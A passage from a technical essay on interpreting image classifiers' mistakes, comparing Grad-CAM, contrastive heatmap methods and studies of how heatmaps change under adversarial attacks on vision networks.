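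The table shows one way this can happen on a 2 by 2 grid. One feature map responds to dogs and affects only the dog score, and another affects only the airliner score. The four values are listed by cell, from top left to bottom right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog score | 10 | 5 |
| Airliner score | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of "airliner" | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Map for "airliner" | 0, 0, 0, 36 | 0, 0, 0, 36 |
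| Map for "dog" | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Airliner" minus "dog" | −40, 0, 0, 36 | −20, 0, 0, 36 |

The airliner map does not change in any cell, so printing its raw values beside the colours would not help. A user who studies it will look for the cause in the bottom-right corner, but the change happened in the top-left corner, which the map leaves blank. The dog map does fall by half there, but the software divides each map by its own maximum, so the two dog heatmaps are also identical.

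Ordinary photographs can produce the same situation without an attacker. A dog half hidden behind a sofa might receive a dog score of 5 where a clear view would have received 10. The user has no earlier version of the image to compare with, but can compare the dog score with those of correctly classified dogs. An unusually low score suggests that the network failed to detect the dog, rather than detecting an airliner.

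The dog score can also fall because something in the picture is evidence against "dog". To find such evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them, so that the heatmap highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. A reversed map for "dog" would highlight an object that lowered the dog score. In the example above, the reversed map would be blank because the evidence for "dog" only became weaker.

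### Subtracting the rival

Contrastive maps build the competition between classes into the heatmap. Piland and colleagues do this by changing the quantity whose gradient Grad-CAM takes. Their method, DiffGradCAM, replaces the class score S_c with

Δ_c = S_c − β

Here β summarises the scores of all the other classes. The rest of the Grad-CAM procedure stays the same. Piland and colleagues tried three definitions of β:

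- the mean of the other scores;
- the highest of the other scores;
- the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the average of their exponentials and gives most weight to the highest scores.

Suppose a model classifies a French horn as a cornet. The tubing contributes 20 to the cornet map and 19 to the French horn map, while the bell contributes 6 and 2, so both maps are brightest on the tubing. Subtracting the French horn map from the cornet map leaves 1 for the tubing and 4 for the bell. The resulting contrastive map is brightest on the bell, which did more to favor cornet over French horn.

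The definition of β greatly affects how much DiffGradCAM's maps differ from ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Piland and colleagues measured the average squared difference on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, after scaling all maps to run from 0 to 1. It was below 0.001 on every network for the mean version, and ranged from 0.031 to 0.094 for the version that subtracts the highest rival. They count the small difference as an advantage because they designed DiffGradCAM to withstand networks trained to produce misleading heatmaps, but to agree with Grad-CAM on networks without such training. They recommend the mean version as the default.

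That default is a poor choice for explaining a mistake. With 1,000 classes, the mean gives each rival a weight of 1/999, so if the dog score falls by 5, the mean falls by only 0.005 and Δ for "airliner" hardly changes. If β is instead the highest rival score, and no class other than "dog" and "airliner" scores above 5, Δ goes from −1 to 4, becoming positive as the prediction changes from "dog" to "airliner".

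The log-sum-exp version is a compromise. Its gradient subtracts each rival class's gradient, weighted by that class's share of the remaining probability, so a single strong rival dominates, while several strong rivals all contribute. Starting Grad-CAM from the softmax probability instead of the pre-softmax score gives the same weighting, apart from a constant factor that scaling removes. Wang and Wang proposed this in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) independently repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

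Eriksson and colleagues used a VGG-16 network trained on 200 bird species and kept only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For these images, the ordinary maps of the top two classes differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. The researchers also confirmed that subtracting the mean changes very little.

In their most useful test, Eriksson and colleagues checked whether the highlighted regions favoured the class in question. They blurred everything except the regions that the map marked as positive for the runner-up class. Considering only the top two classes, the runner-up's average probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM, still behind the original winner, and to 0.759 with the contrastive version, which put it ahead. This is good evidence that contrastive maps locate what separates two close competitors.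 However, the averages do not treat wrong predictions separately, and the selection excludes very confident mistakes such as an airliner at 0.9999.

Subtraction is also much less useful if the software discards negative numbers, as DiffGradCAM does by keeping Grad-CAM's ReLU step. In the table, "airliner" minus "dog" changes from −40 to −20 in one corner and stays at 36 in the other. ReLU sets the negative corner to zero in both cases, so the map doesn't show the change. Eriksson and colleagues left ReLU out and coloured positive regions red and negative ones blue. On such a map, the alteration would make the blue corner paler relative to the red one.

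### CASE and the overlap between maps

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often the maps of two classes coincide. For each image, they computed maps for the two most likely classes, took the top 5% of pixels in each, and recorded the share of pixels the two sets had in common. They tested statistically whether the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two randomly placed sets of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM met this standard for DenseNet but not for ResNet, VGG or ConvNeXt.

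Grad-CAM's success on DenseNet depended on which layer supplied the feature maps. Williamson and colleagues first used the network's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer that follows, nearly all the feature maps were active and Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet too. Two people who apply Grad-CAM to the same prediction can therefore disagree about whether the maps distinguish the classes, because they chose different layers.

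Their own method, CASE, removes from a class's gradient whatever it shares with the classes that the network tends to confuse with it:

1. The software looks up, in a table of the network's errors on a separate set of images, the three classes most often confused with the explained class.
2. It computes the gradient of the explained class's score with respect to the last feature maps, which gives a long list of numbers, g.
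3. It does the same for the three rivals and averages their gradients into a second list, r.
4. It subtracts from g the part that points in the same direction as r.
5. It multiplies the result by the feature maps, adds them up, applies ReLU and enlarges the grid as Grad-CAM does.

Step 4 is a projection:

g′ = g − [ (g · r) / (r · r) ] r

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose there are two feature maps, one for fur and one for a flat muzzle. The explained class has gradients g of 3 and 1, and the rivals' average gradients r are 2 and 0. Then g · r is 6 and r · r is 4, so the software subtracts 1.5 times r, or 3 and 0, from g. This leaves 0 for fur and 1 for the muzzle, whereas ordinary subtraction would have left 1 for each. CASE removes the fur entirely, even though fur raises the explained class's score more than it raises the rivals' average.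 Its map therefore shows what is distinctive about a class and doesn't add up to the gap between two scores.

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but it is less clear whether its maps are more faithful. When Williamson and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels each method ranked highest, ResNet's confidence fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within chance. On VGG, masking the pixels chosen by two other methods lowered confidence significantly more than masking those chosen by CASE. Williamson and colleagues explain that removing evidence shared by several classes can reduce confidence more than removing evidence specific to one.

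Two heatmaps can overlap heavily and both be faithful. If the tubing is the main support for both "cornet" and "French horn", faithful answers to "Why P?" should highlight it for both classes. The overlap test penalises these heatmaps for not answering a contrastive question, which they were not meant to answer.

Williamson and colleagues tested CASE only on images that the networks had classified correctly. CASE also chooses its three rival classes from those the network usually confuses with the class being explained, regardless of the image. The classes most often confused with "airliner" are probably other aircraft, so a CASE map for the altered photograph would tend to show what distinguishes an airliner from a warplane. To learn why the network didn't predict "boxer", the user would have to replace the three rivals with "boxer".

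### Causes without a location

Contrast cannot repair a heatmap when the cause of the error has no particular place in the image. In a network with global average pooling, the gap between the predicted class P and the true class Q is

S_P − S_Q = (b_P − b_Q) + mean of (M_P − M_Q)

The biases, b, are not assigned to any cell. If they differ by 2 in favour of the wrong class and the total gap between the two scores is only 1, the contrastive map has a mean of −1. The image as a whole then favoured the right class, and no region explains why the network chose the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues found that biases hardly affected accuracy, so such cases should be uncommon and limited to images where the two classes have close scores.

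A change in lighting or added noise is a more likely cause of the error. If it shifts the gap between the two class scores by the same amount in every cell, the contrastive map is nearly flat, and rescaling can turn a trivial variation into a hot spot. An attacker's changes may also be spread over the whole image.

Missing evidence is harder to show on a heatmap than evidence in the wrong place. If a ball hides the dog's muzzle, the network may predict "airliner" because the hidden muzzle can't raise the dog score. The cells over the ball contain no dog evidence to highlight, and a contrastive map may be close to zero there.

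Zhang and colleagues developed a method for misclassified images that can reveal some of these gaps by substituting features from other images. It finds the cell in the last layer's grid that contributes most to the prediction and replaces it with a similar cell from one of 20 correctly classified images, choosing one that also makes the correct class more likely. It repeats this until the network predicts the correct class or 100 replacements have been made. One heatmap then shows the removed features, which had supported the wrong class, and another shows the added features, which support the correct one. A bright area in the second heatmap may mark where the network did not detect evidence it needed for the correct class. The method requires the true class, though, and it finds only one set of changes that would have corrected the prediction. Other sets might have worked as well, and none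 of them necessarily corresponds to the cause of the error.

### Matching the map to the question

Much of the confusion about these maps comes from not stating which question they should answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise, as in "Why husky?", or contrastive, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" The granularity is either a single class or a group, as in "Why dog?" A question can also mix the two levels of granularity, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" Fur texture might be a good answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but useless for "Why dog and not cat?"

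The rule for a wrong prediction is to write the question down, including the rival class, before computing any map:

| What the user wants to know | What to explain |
|---|---|
| Is the thing the network named somewhere in the picture? | The predicted class |
| Did the network detect the real object at all? | The true class, with its score beside the map |
| Why did one of two similar classes win? | The predicted class minus the true class |
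| Why did the network choose the wrong kind of thing altogether? | The predicted class, or its group, minus the group of the true class |
| What was the closest alternative, if nobody knows the true class? | The predicted class minus the runner-up |

A single rival is the better choice when the user is unsure. In Elisha and colleagues' experiments, contrastive Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 22.64 against one rival and 4.52 against the rest of the group. The researchers suggest that many similar classes dilute the evidence. Part of the gap, however, arises because the two scores use different formulas, and the group formula averages over many small probabilities. A group is still the natural rival for the airliner, because the network has classes for many breeds of dog and the evidence for "dog" may be split among them. With either choice, the contrastive map should keep its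 negative values and appear beside both class scores, since a fall in the true class's score may be the only visible sign of what happened.

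## What heatmaps show on adversarial images

Researchers can compare heatmaps of an adversarial image and its original, which the network classified differently. Ordinary mistakes don't come with such a pair. The results look contradictory, because the map stays on the object in some studies but moves elsewhere or spreads out in others. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2017, so they are better evidence about the heatmap methods than about current classifiers. Vision transformers may respond to attacks differently.

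### The published airliner map

In the airliner experiment, the oldest of these, the alteration reduced VGG-16's probability for "boxer" from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and left "tiger cat" at 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Selvaraju and colleagues then found that the Grad-CAM maps for these two classes still highlighted the dog and the cat, and took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

The first version of the paper includes only these maps of the attacked photograph, so it leaves the wrong answer unexplained. A later version adds maps for "airliner" and for "space shuttle", the second most probable class with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and softens the claim to "fairly robust". Selvaraju and colleagues write that both new maps seem to highlight the background. The red patch over the dog's head was a hypothetical example, and the real map apparently had its highest values elsewhere.

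Several explanations would produce the same map. The plain background may have supported "airliner" because it resembled sky. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) notes that aeroplanes often appear against the sky and that most classifiers become less confident without it. Alternatively, the attacker's changes may have worked best in the background, or Grad-CAM may have coloured cells that VGG-16 did not use. Selvaraju and colleagues did not report covering the background to see whether the airliner score fell, and they showed only one attacked photograph.

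The dog and cat maps are also weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The tiny probability for "boxer" only compares its score with the airliner score. Under softmax, the gap between the two scores is

S_airliner − S_boxer = ln(0.9999 / 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰) ≈ 46

The attack could have opened this gap entirely by raising the airliner score. The evidence for "boxer" would then be intact, and a correct map would still highlight the dog. But before the attack, the boxer was two to four times as probable as the tiger cat, depending on the version of the paper, and afterwards the cat was about 5,900 times as probable as the boxer. The boxer score must therefore have fallen by 9 or 10 relative to the tiger cat score, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum can't show such a change.

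### A few pixels or all of them

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The pixel attack changes a few pixels strongly and needs only the network's outputs. Projected gradient descent changes every pixel slightly. It follows the network's gradients in repeated steps and keeps the change to each pixel below a limit.

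They mapped the true class and the wrong class that the attack produced, on both the original and the attacked image. They used Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer and a gradient map over the pixels, made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

| Map | Explained class | After the pixel attack | After projected gradient descent |
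|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | True class | Little change | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM | Wrong class | Moves towards or away from the altered pixels | Moves to the region that had supported the true class |
| Gradient map | True class | Little change | Spreads out around the object |
| Gradient map | Wrong class | Moves to the altered pixels | Spreads out around the object |

Someone who views Grad-CAM maps only for the predicted class sees the same region highlighted before and after a projected gradient descent attack, even though that region supports the right class before the attack and the wrong one after it.

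These are judgements by eye, which Kotyan and Vargas illustrate with three images for the pixel attack and two for projected gradient descent. They conclude that attacks divert the network's attention rather than "naively" fooling it. That is a strong conclusion from so few images, especially as the maps cannot show whether the shift in attention caused the error.

Kotyan and Vargas's distorted maps for the true class also seem to contradict the dog and cat maps of Selvaraju and colleagues. This may be partly because Kotyan and Vargas, in their formulas, take the gradient of the class probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score before softmax. A map based on the probability subtracts evidence for other classes from evidence for the true class, and here nearly all of the subtracted evidence is for the wrong class.

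Suppose that after an attack, a cell still contributes 20 to the dog map but now contributes 30 to the airliner map. A map made from the dog score has the value 20 there and shows the cell in red. A map made from the dog probability has a value proportional to 20 − 30, or −10, which ReLU sets to zero, leaving the cell blank. With the same network and attacked image, one researcher could therefore correctly report that the dog map survived and another that it vanished, because one used the score and the other used the probability.

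### Measuring the shift in five face-recognition networks

Instead of judging maps by eye, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, used a numerical measure of the difference. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people from a collection of face photographs and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

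x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the network's error on the correct label and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the changes on ResNet50 and applied them to all five networks.

They compared the Grad-CAM map of each clean image with the map of its attacked version using the structural similarity index, SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. They inverted and rescaled it into an index they call NISSIM:

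NISSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

Identical maps have an SSIM of 1, which gives a NISSIM of 0. An SSIM of 0 means no structural similarity and gives a NISSIM of 0.5. The table shows the average NISSIM over the test images for a weak attack and for the strongest one, beside the networks' accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | NISSIM, ε = 0.01 | NISSIM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
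| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

Chakraborty and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the networks fail because the regions they rely on shift. At ε = 0.01 the attack barely affected accuracy, yet the maps changed on average half as much as at ε = 0.1. At the highest attack strength, ResNet50 and Inception v3 had almost the same map shift, but one recognised 71% of the faces and the other 25%. Between ε = 0.075 and ε = 0.1, Inception v3 lost another 10 percentage points of accuracy while its average map shift stayed at about 0.30.

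The maps evidently respond to noise in the image even when the prediction doesn't change. Adding random noise of the same strength would have shown how much of the shift was specific to the attack. The averages also mix images on which the attack succeeded with images on which it failed, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify which class the maps explain. If the maps explain the predicted class, a successful attack changes both the image and the class being explained, and NISSIM can't separate the two effects.

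A NISSIM of 0.28 also doesn't show how the heatmap changed. The highlighted region could have expanded, shrunk or moved to the background. Chakraborty and colleagues saw all three when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and they found no way to predict which would happen.

### When the map should change

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) reported that every existing method they tried produced maps that looked the same for a clean image and its attacked version. They attacked VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method, a version of it that takes several small steps, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that makes a wrong class rank first. Each map explained the class the network predicted, which was the right class for the clean image and a wrong one for the attacked image.

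Gu and Tresp considered counting this as a strength, because the maps still identify the object under attack. They decided it was a failure, since a network that gives a different answer should get a different explanation. Their disagreement with Selvaraju and colleagues mostly disappears once we specify which class the map explains. A map for "dog" should highlight the dog as long as the dog score still depends on it. A map for the predicted class has to explain "dog" before the attack and "airliner" after it, and if the two maps are identical, the method may be ignoring the class.

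*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when an attack changes the network's prediction. The fast gradient sign method changed VGG-16's prediction for a photograph from "panda" to "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, a related method, hardly changed. The paper argues that both methods partly reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the class. If so, their maps would show a sharp outline of a panda whatever the network predicted.

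Gu and Tresp found that guided backpropagation does preserve some information about the class, but that rescaling the map hides it. On photographs with several labelled objects, the maps for two of the classes had non-zero values at almost exactly the same pixels, while their average values differed by as much as 80%. To bring out the difference, they divide each map by the sum of its values, subtract one from the other and keep the positive part:

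D_k = max(0, s_k / |s_k| − s_m / |s_m|)

Here s_k and s_m are the maps of classes k and m, and |s| is the sum of a map's values. The method repeats this calculation for the red, green and blue channels separately. For a clean photograph of a sheepdog, the new map highlighted the head, but for the attacked versions it highlighted the background and parts of the body. In another photograph, an attack changed the classification from "vulture" to "kite", another bird of prey, and the map moved from the head to the wings. When the attack failed, the map stayed on the head.

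They also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered by disturbing pixels in the attacked images in the order each map ranked them. Disturbing the pixels that the new maps ranked highest restored more correct answers than using the other maps. This is better evidence than the pictures, but adversarial changes are easily disrupted. Prakash and colleagues recovered many correct answers just by replacing randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. A map that points to the background may therefore do well without identifying the pixels responsible for the error, because disturbing the background can damage the attack while leaving the real object intact.

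### Promotion and suppression

An attack can change a prediction by raising the score of the wrong class or by lowering the score of the right one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each part of an alteration did of both. They divided the attacked image into regions of 13 by 13 pixels, undid the alteration in one region at a time and recorded two numbers for region i:

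- d_0,i, the rise in the true class's score;
- d_t,i, the fall in the score of the target class, the wrong class that the attacker had chosen.

They then computed

r_i = log₂(d_t,i / d_0,i)

If undoing the alteration to one region lowers the score for "computer" by 4 and raises the score for "badger" by 1, then r is 2. Xu and colleagues call an alteration promotion-dominated when r is above 1, suppression-dominated when it is below −1, and balanced in between. In an image of a badger that the Carlini and Wagner attack caused to be classified as "computer", the alterations to most regions mainly promoted "computer".

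The researchers used ResNet and Inception networks trained on ImageNet. For each case, they made class activation maps for the true class and the target class on both the clean and the attacked image, giving four maps. For the badger image, they divided all four maps by the largest value in any of them. On this common scale, the attack visibly weakened the map for the true class, badger, and strengthened the map for the target class, computer.

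The effect extends to individual feature maps. Xu and colleagues identified feature maps in a ResNet-152 that respond to particular objects, materials or colours, and tracked them through an attack that changed the prediction from "airliner" to "seashore". In the last layers, the response to aeroplanes weakened and the response to beaches grew. An early feature map for blue remained active in both versions of the image, presumably because sky and sea are both blue. These results don't settle whether the new beach response detects a real feature of the photograph.

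Xu and colleagues also examined where the alterations lie. They took the 30% of the image that a map ranked highest and measured what share of the alteration's overall size fell inside it:

IS = ‖B ∘ δ‖ / ‖δ‖

B is 1 inside the highlighted area and 0 outside it, δ is the alteration, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. An alteration spread evenly over the image would score √0.3, or about 0.55, so a score around one half is not evidence that the map locates the alteration. Over 5,000 images, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method had the lowest scores, and an attack designed to concentrate its changes in a few regions had the highest. Replacing class activation maps with two other heatmap methods made little difference. How well a map matches the altered pixels therefore depends largely on how the attack distributes its changes.

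Attackers also benefit from changing pixels outside the region that supports the true class. Xu and colleagues examined an attack that turned "flatworm" into "knot". When they restricted it to the area highlighted for "flatworm", the largest regional change rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original attack also promoted "knot", whose supporting region lay elsewhere. This makes it less surprising that a map for "airliner" highlights the background, though it doesn't establish that the background caused that error.

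Even careful researchers can read too much into these regions. An attack switched a classifier's label for one photograph from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", and Xu and colleagues locate the changes that promote the new label "at the face of bullfrog". The true label is a dog, so the frog's face seems to come from the target label rather than from the picture.

### Attacks that land on the runner-up

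The airliner was an extreme target, and many attacks end at a much more plausible class. Prakash and colleagues found that in 38% of cases, the wrong prediction was the class that the network had ranked second for the clean image. If the wrong prediction were random among the 999 wrong ImageNet classes, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. The second-ranked class is often closely related to the first, such as "African elephant" for an Indian elephant.

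Many attacks are designed to cause any error with the smallest possible change to the pixels. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph scores of 10 for "boxer", 9 for another breed of dog and 1 for "airliner". The attacker has to close a gap of 1 to get the other breed and a gap of 9 to get the airliner. A smaller gap is a considerable advantage, though it doesn't always require a smaller change to the image, because some scores respond more strongly to changes in the pixels.

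An attack that changes the predicted class from one dog breed to another can leave the heatmap almost unchanged, because the model uses the dog's head and coat to identify both breeds. This would help explain why some studies find that predicted-class maps stay on the object. The picture also contains visible evidence for the wrong breed, so a viewer may find the map persuasive even though the attacker's changes are what changed the prediction.

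Prakash and colleagues wanted a map that would locate the object despite an attack, so that their defence could disturb the background more than the object. They found that a successful attack usually leaves the other top-ranked classes in place, and they combined the maps of the five most probable classes:

M̂ = M₁/2 + M₂/4 + M₃/8 + M₄/16 + M₅/32

M₁ is the map of the most probable class, M₂ that of the second, and so on. If an attack only swaps the first two classes, M̂ changes by a quarter of the difference between their maps, which is close to zero for two similar breeds. This stability helps locate the dog, but it removes most of the information that could distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

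The same finding affects the choice of a contrastive map. When an attack has swapped the top two classes, the runner-up on the attacked image is the true class, so subtracting its map gives the right comparison even if the true label is unknown. In the photograph misclassified as "airliner", the runner-up was "space shuttle", but neither aircraft was present. Subtracting the "space shuttle" map would remove the background that both classes share and leave only what distinguishes the two classes.

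### Attack, explained class and layer

The remaining disagreements depend on the strength of the attack and which part of the network the researcher examines. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) tested VGG-16 with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. In its examples, the maps still locate the object. The Eigen-CAM method displays the main pattern in the last feature maps without using any class, so an attack can change the map only by changing that pattern.

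The paper infers that adversarial noise acts more on the fully connected layers than on the convolutional ones. This inference needs some care, because altered pixels can affect the later layers only by changing the feature maps. But those changes can be small. Suppose 512 feature maps feed a class score with weights of 1 or −1, and an attack shifts the average of each map by 0.02 in the direction that helps the class. The score rises by 512 × 0.02, or about 10. The main pattern in the feature maps could stay on the dog, while a heatmap for one class, which uses that class's weights, might change a great deal.

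Other attacks have a more local effect inside the network. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an adversarial image of a panda that VGG-16 classified as a beagle with a probability of 0.46. An expert compared the network's activations for this image with those for ordinary beagle images and found a feature map strongly active in the top right corner. He concluded that the network had detected a black nose there. This is one person's reading of one image, but it explains the error more specifically than a heatmap that sums all the feature maps.

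Looking at an earlier layer is not a simple remedy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the changes there can be too subtle to interpret, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM locates objects progressively worse in earlier layers. A heatmap that barely changes at an early layer but shifts at the last one is consistent with an attack whose effect grows through the network.

The class chosen for a heatmap matters even when an attack fails. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses the final convolutional block to make Grad-CAM maps of the attacker's target class. After a successful attack, the map shows the regions that supported the new prediction. After a failed attack, it still shows regions that support the target class, but not strongly enough to make it the top prediction. The paper uses the maps only to illustrate location and does not claim that they establish what caused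 the prediction. An image can also be made to mislead both the classifier and its heatmap, as Xu and colleagues note, so a map that looks unchanged after an attack is no evidence that the prediction is sound.

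## What a correct explanation of a wrong prediction would be

We can't judge whether a heatmap should change after an attack without knowing what a correct map of a wrong prediction would look like. That depends on what the user wants explained and on what in the image the network responded to, which researchers still dispute.

### Four questions about one error

Someone who asks why a network classified the boxer as an airliner may have any of four questions in mind:

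| Question | What the answer compares | What the user needs besides the image and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the airliner score high? | The image with and without some of its parts | A choice of what replaces the missing parts |
| Why did "airliner" beat "boxer"? | Two class scores for one image | The name of the rival class |
| Why did the answer change? | The altered image and the clean one | The clean image |
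| Why did the model err? | The prediction and the truth | The true class, and often the training data |

*PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a method for ranking image regions by their support for a class, tests two of these separately on misclassified photographs. It searches for the regions that support the wrong class in one test and those that support the true class in another. The paper describes the wrong class as easier because the model already favours it. The ranking for the wrong class helps explain why the airliner score is high, but explaining why "airliner" scored higher than "boxer" requires a contrastive map.

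An explanation of why the model erred has to refer to the correct label, which is not part of the network's computation. In the ImageNet photograph of an ox beside a barn, "barn" counts as an error because the label is "ox". If an annotator changed the label to "barn", the same answer would be correct, but the pixels, weights, class scores and any heatmap computed from them would be unchanged. A heatmap can help show how the network arrived at "barn", but it does not show that the answer is wrong.

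An error may come partly from the images the model was trained on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examines a photograph of a sheep that a model classified as a dog. Its method estimates how one more training step on each training image would change the model's error on the sheep. The images estimated to increase the error most included one of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. Maps laid over these training images highlighted the dogs. A heatmap of the misclassified sheep could not have shown this. The method only estimates the effect of one further step from the finished model, so it does not prove that the model would have recognised the sheep without training on those images.

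Users easily mistake the numbers in a map for causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, lists "Feature i caused the prediction" among the claims made in published applied papers. It says that no standard method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This caution matters most when explaining why the model erred, because the answer involves the world as well as the network. A claim about the network alone is easier to check, since anyone with access can change the image and rerun the network.

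### Location and content

A heatmap scores each location in an image but doesn't identify what the network found there. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a method that supplies phrases instead. For a photograph of a jay that a model had classified as a little blue heron, the method produced "wetland habitat", while older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion" that would fit almost any bird. A heatmap might have highlighted the area around the jay, but the user would have had to guess whether the network had responded to water, plants or light. Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background probably misled the model, though this evidence is circumstantial. Placing the same jay against other backgrounds would test the explanation directly.

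In the jay's case a location would at least have been a useful hint. It can also be worthless, as a very simple classifier shows. Suppose the airliner score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values x_i, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight w_i be either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. Together they add

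150,528 × 0.01 × (1/255) ≈ 5.9

If the other class scores stay the same, raising a class's score by 5.9 raises its probability from 1% to 79%. Random changes of the same size to each input would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that one reason tiny alterations can fool a network is that their effects add up over many inputs.

Each value contributes 1/150,528 of the rise in the score, or about 0.0007%, so a faithful map of why the score rose is uniform. Restoring any tenth of the values to what they had been would remove a tenth of the rise.

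The same classifier shows why the questions need separate maps. A map that explains why the score is high would show each product w_i x_i, which is 0.005 or −0.005 for a mid-grey value. The attack changes each product by less than 1%, so the maps of the clean and attacked images would look the same. Both would be correct, even though the attack raised the score by 5.9.

Although the attack has no location in the image, its pattern of increases and decreases matches the signs of the weights exactly, and someone who knew that pattern would know why the score rose. If the signs are scattered, the pattern looks like noise to a person.

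Real networks are nonlinear and their weights differ, so a faithful map of an attack will usually have some structure. The few-pixel attack that Kotyan and Vargas studied, for example, has a definite location. The uniform map is an extreme case, but it shows that a map without a hot spot is not necessarily bad.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A real network's weights come from training, so the pattern that an attacker exploits might be something the network learned from real photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often is. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

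E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it favor the wrong class with a change that nobody notices. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

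To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered every image in a training set slightly, so that a standard network put it in a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

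When they chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%, and 87.9% of those in a reduced version of ImageNet. They also used a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog as a cat. The visible content then trained the network to give wrong answers, but it still reached 43.7% and 64.4%. The alterations must therefore have contained something that real cats share.

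How much they contained is less certain. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the random version on ImageNet. Such traces don't explain the fixed-rule result as easily, because the robust features in that version point to the wrong class.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether these patterns are broadly useful. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. They divided each network's accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that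 work mainly for one kind of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers more hope of interpreting these features, arguing that some are entangled with meaningful ones, so an alteration that looks like noise may still relate to something visible.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the airliner, the attacker added a faint pattern that photographs of real airliners also contain. A good explanation would have to display that pattern, probably magnified, and show that it predicts "airliner" on ordinary photographs. A heatmap could at most show where the pattern was strongest.

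### Flaws that belong to one network

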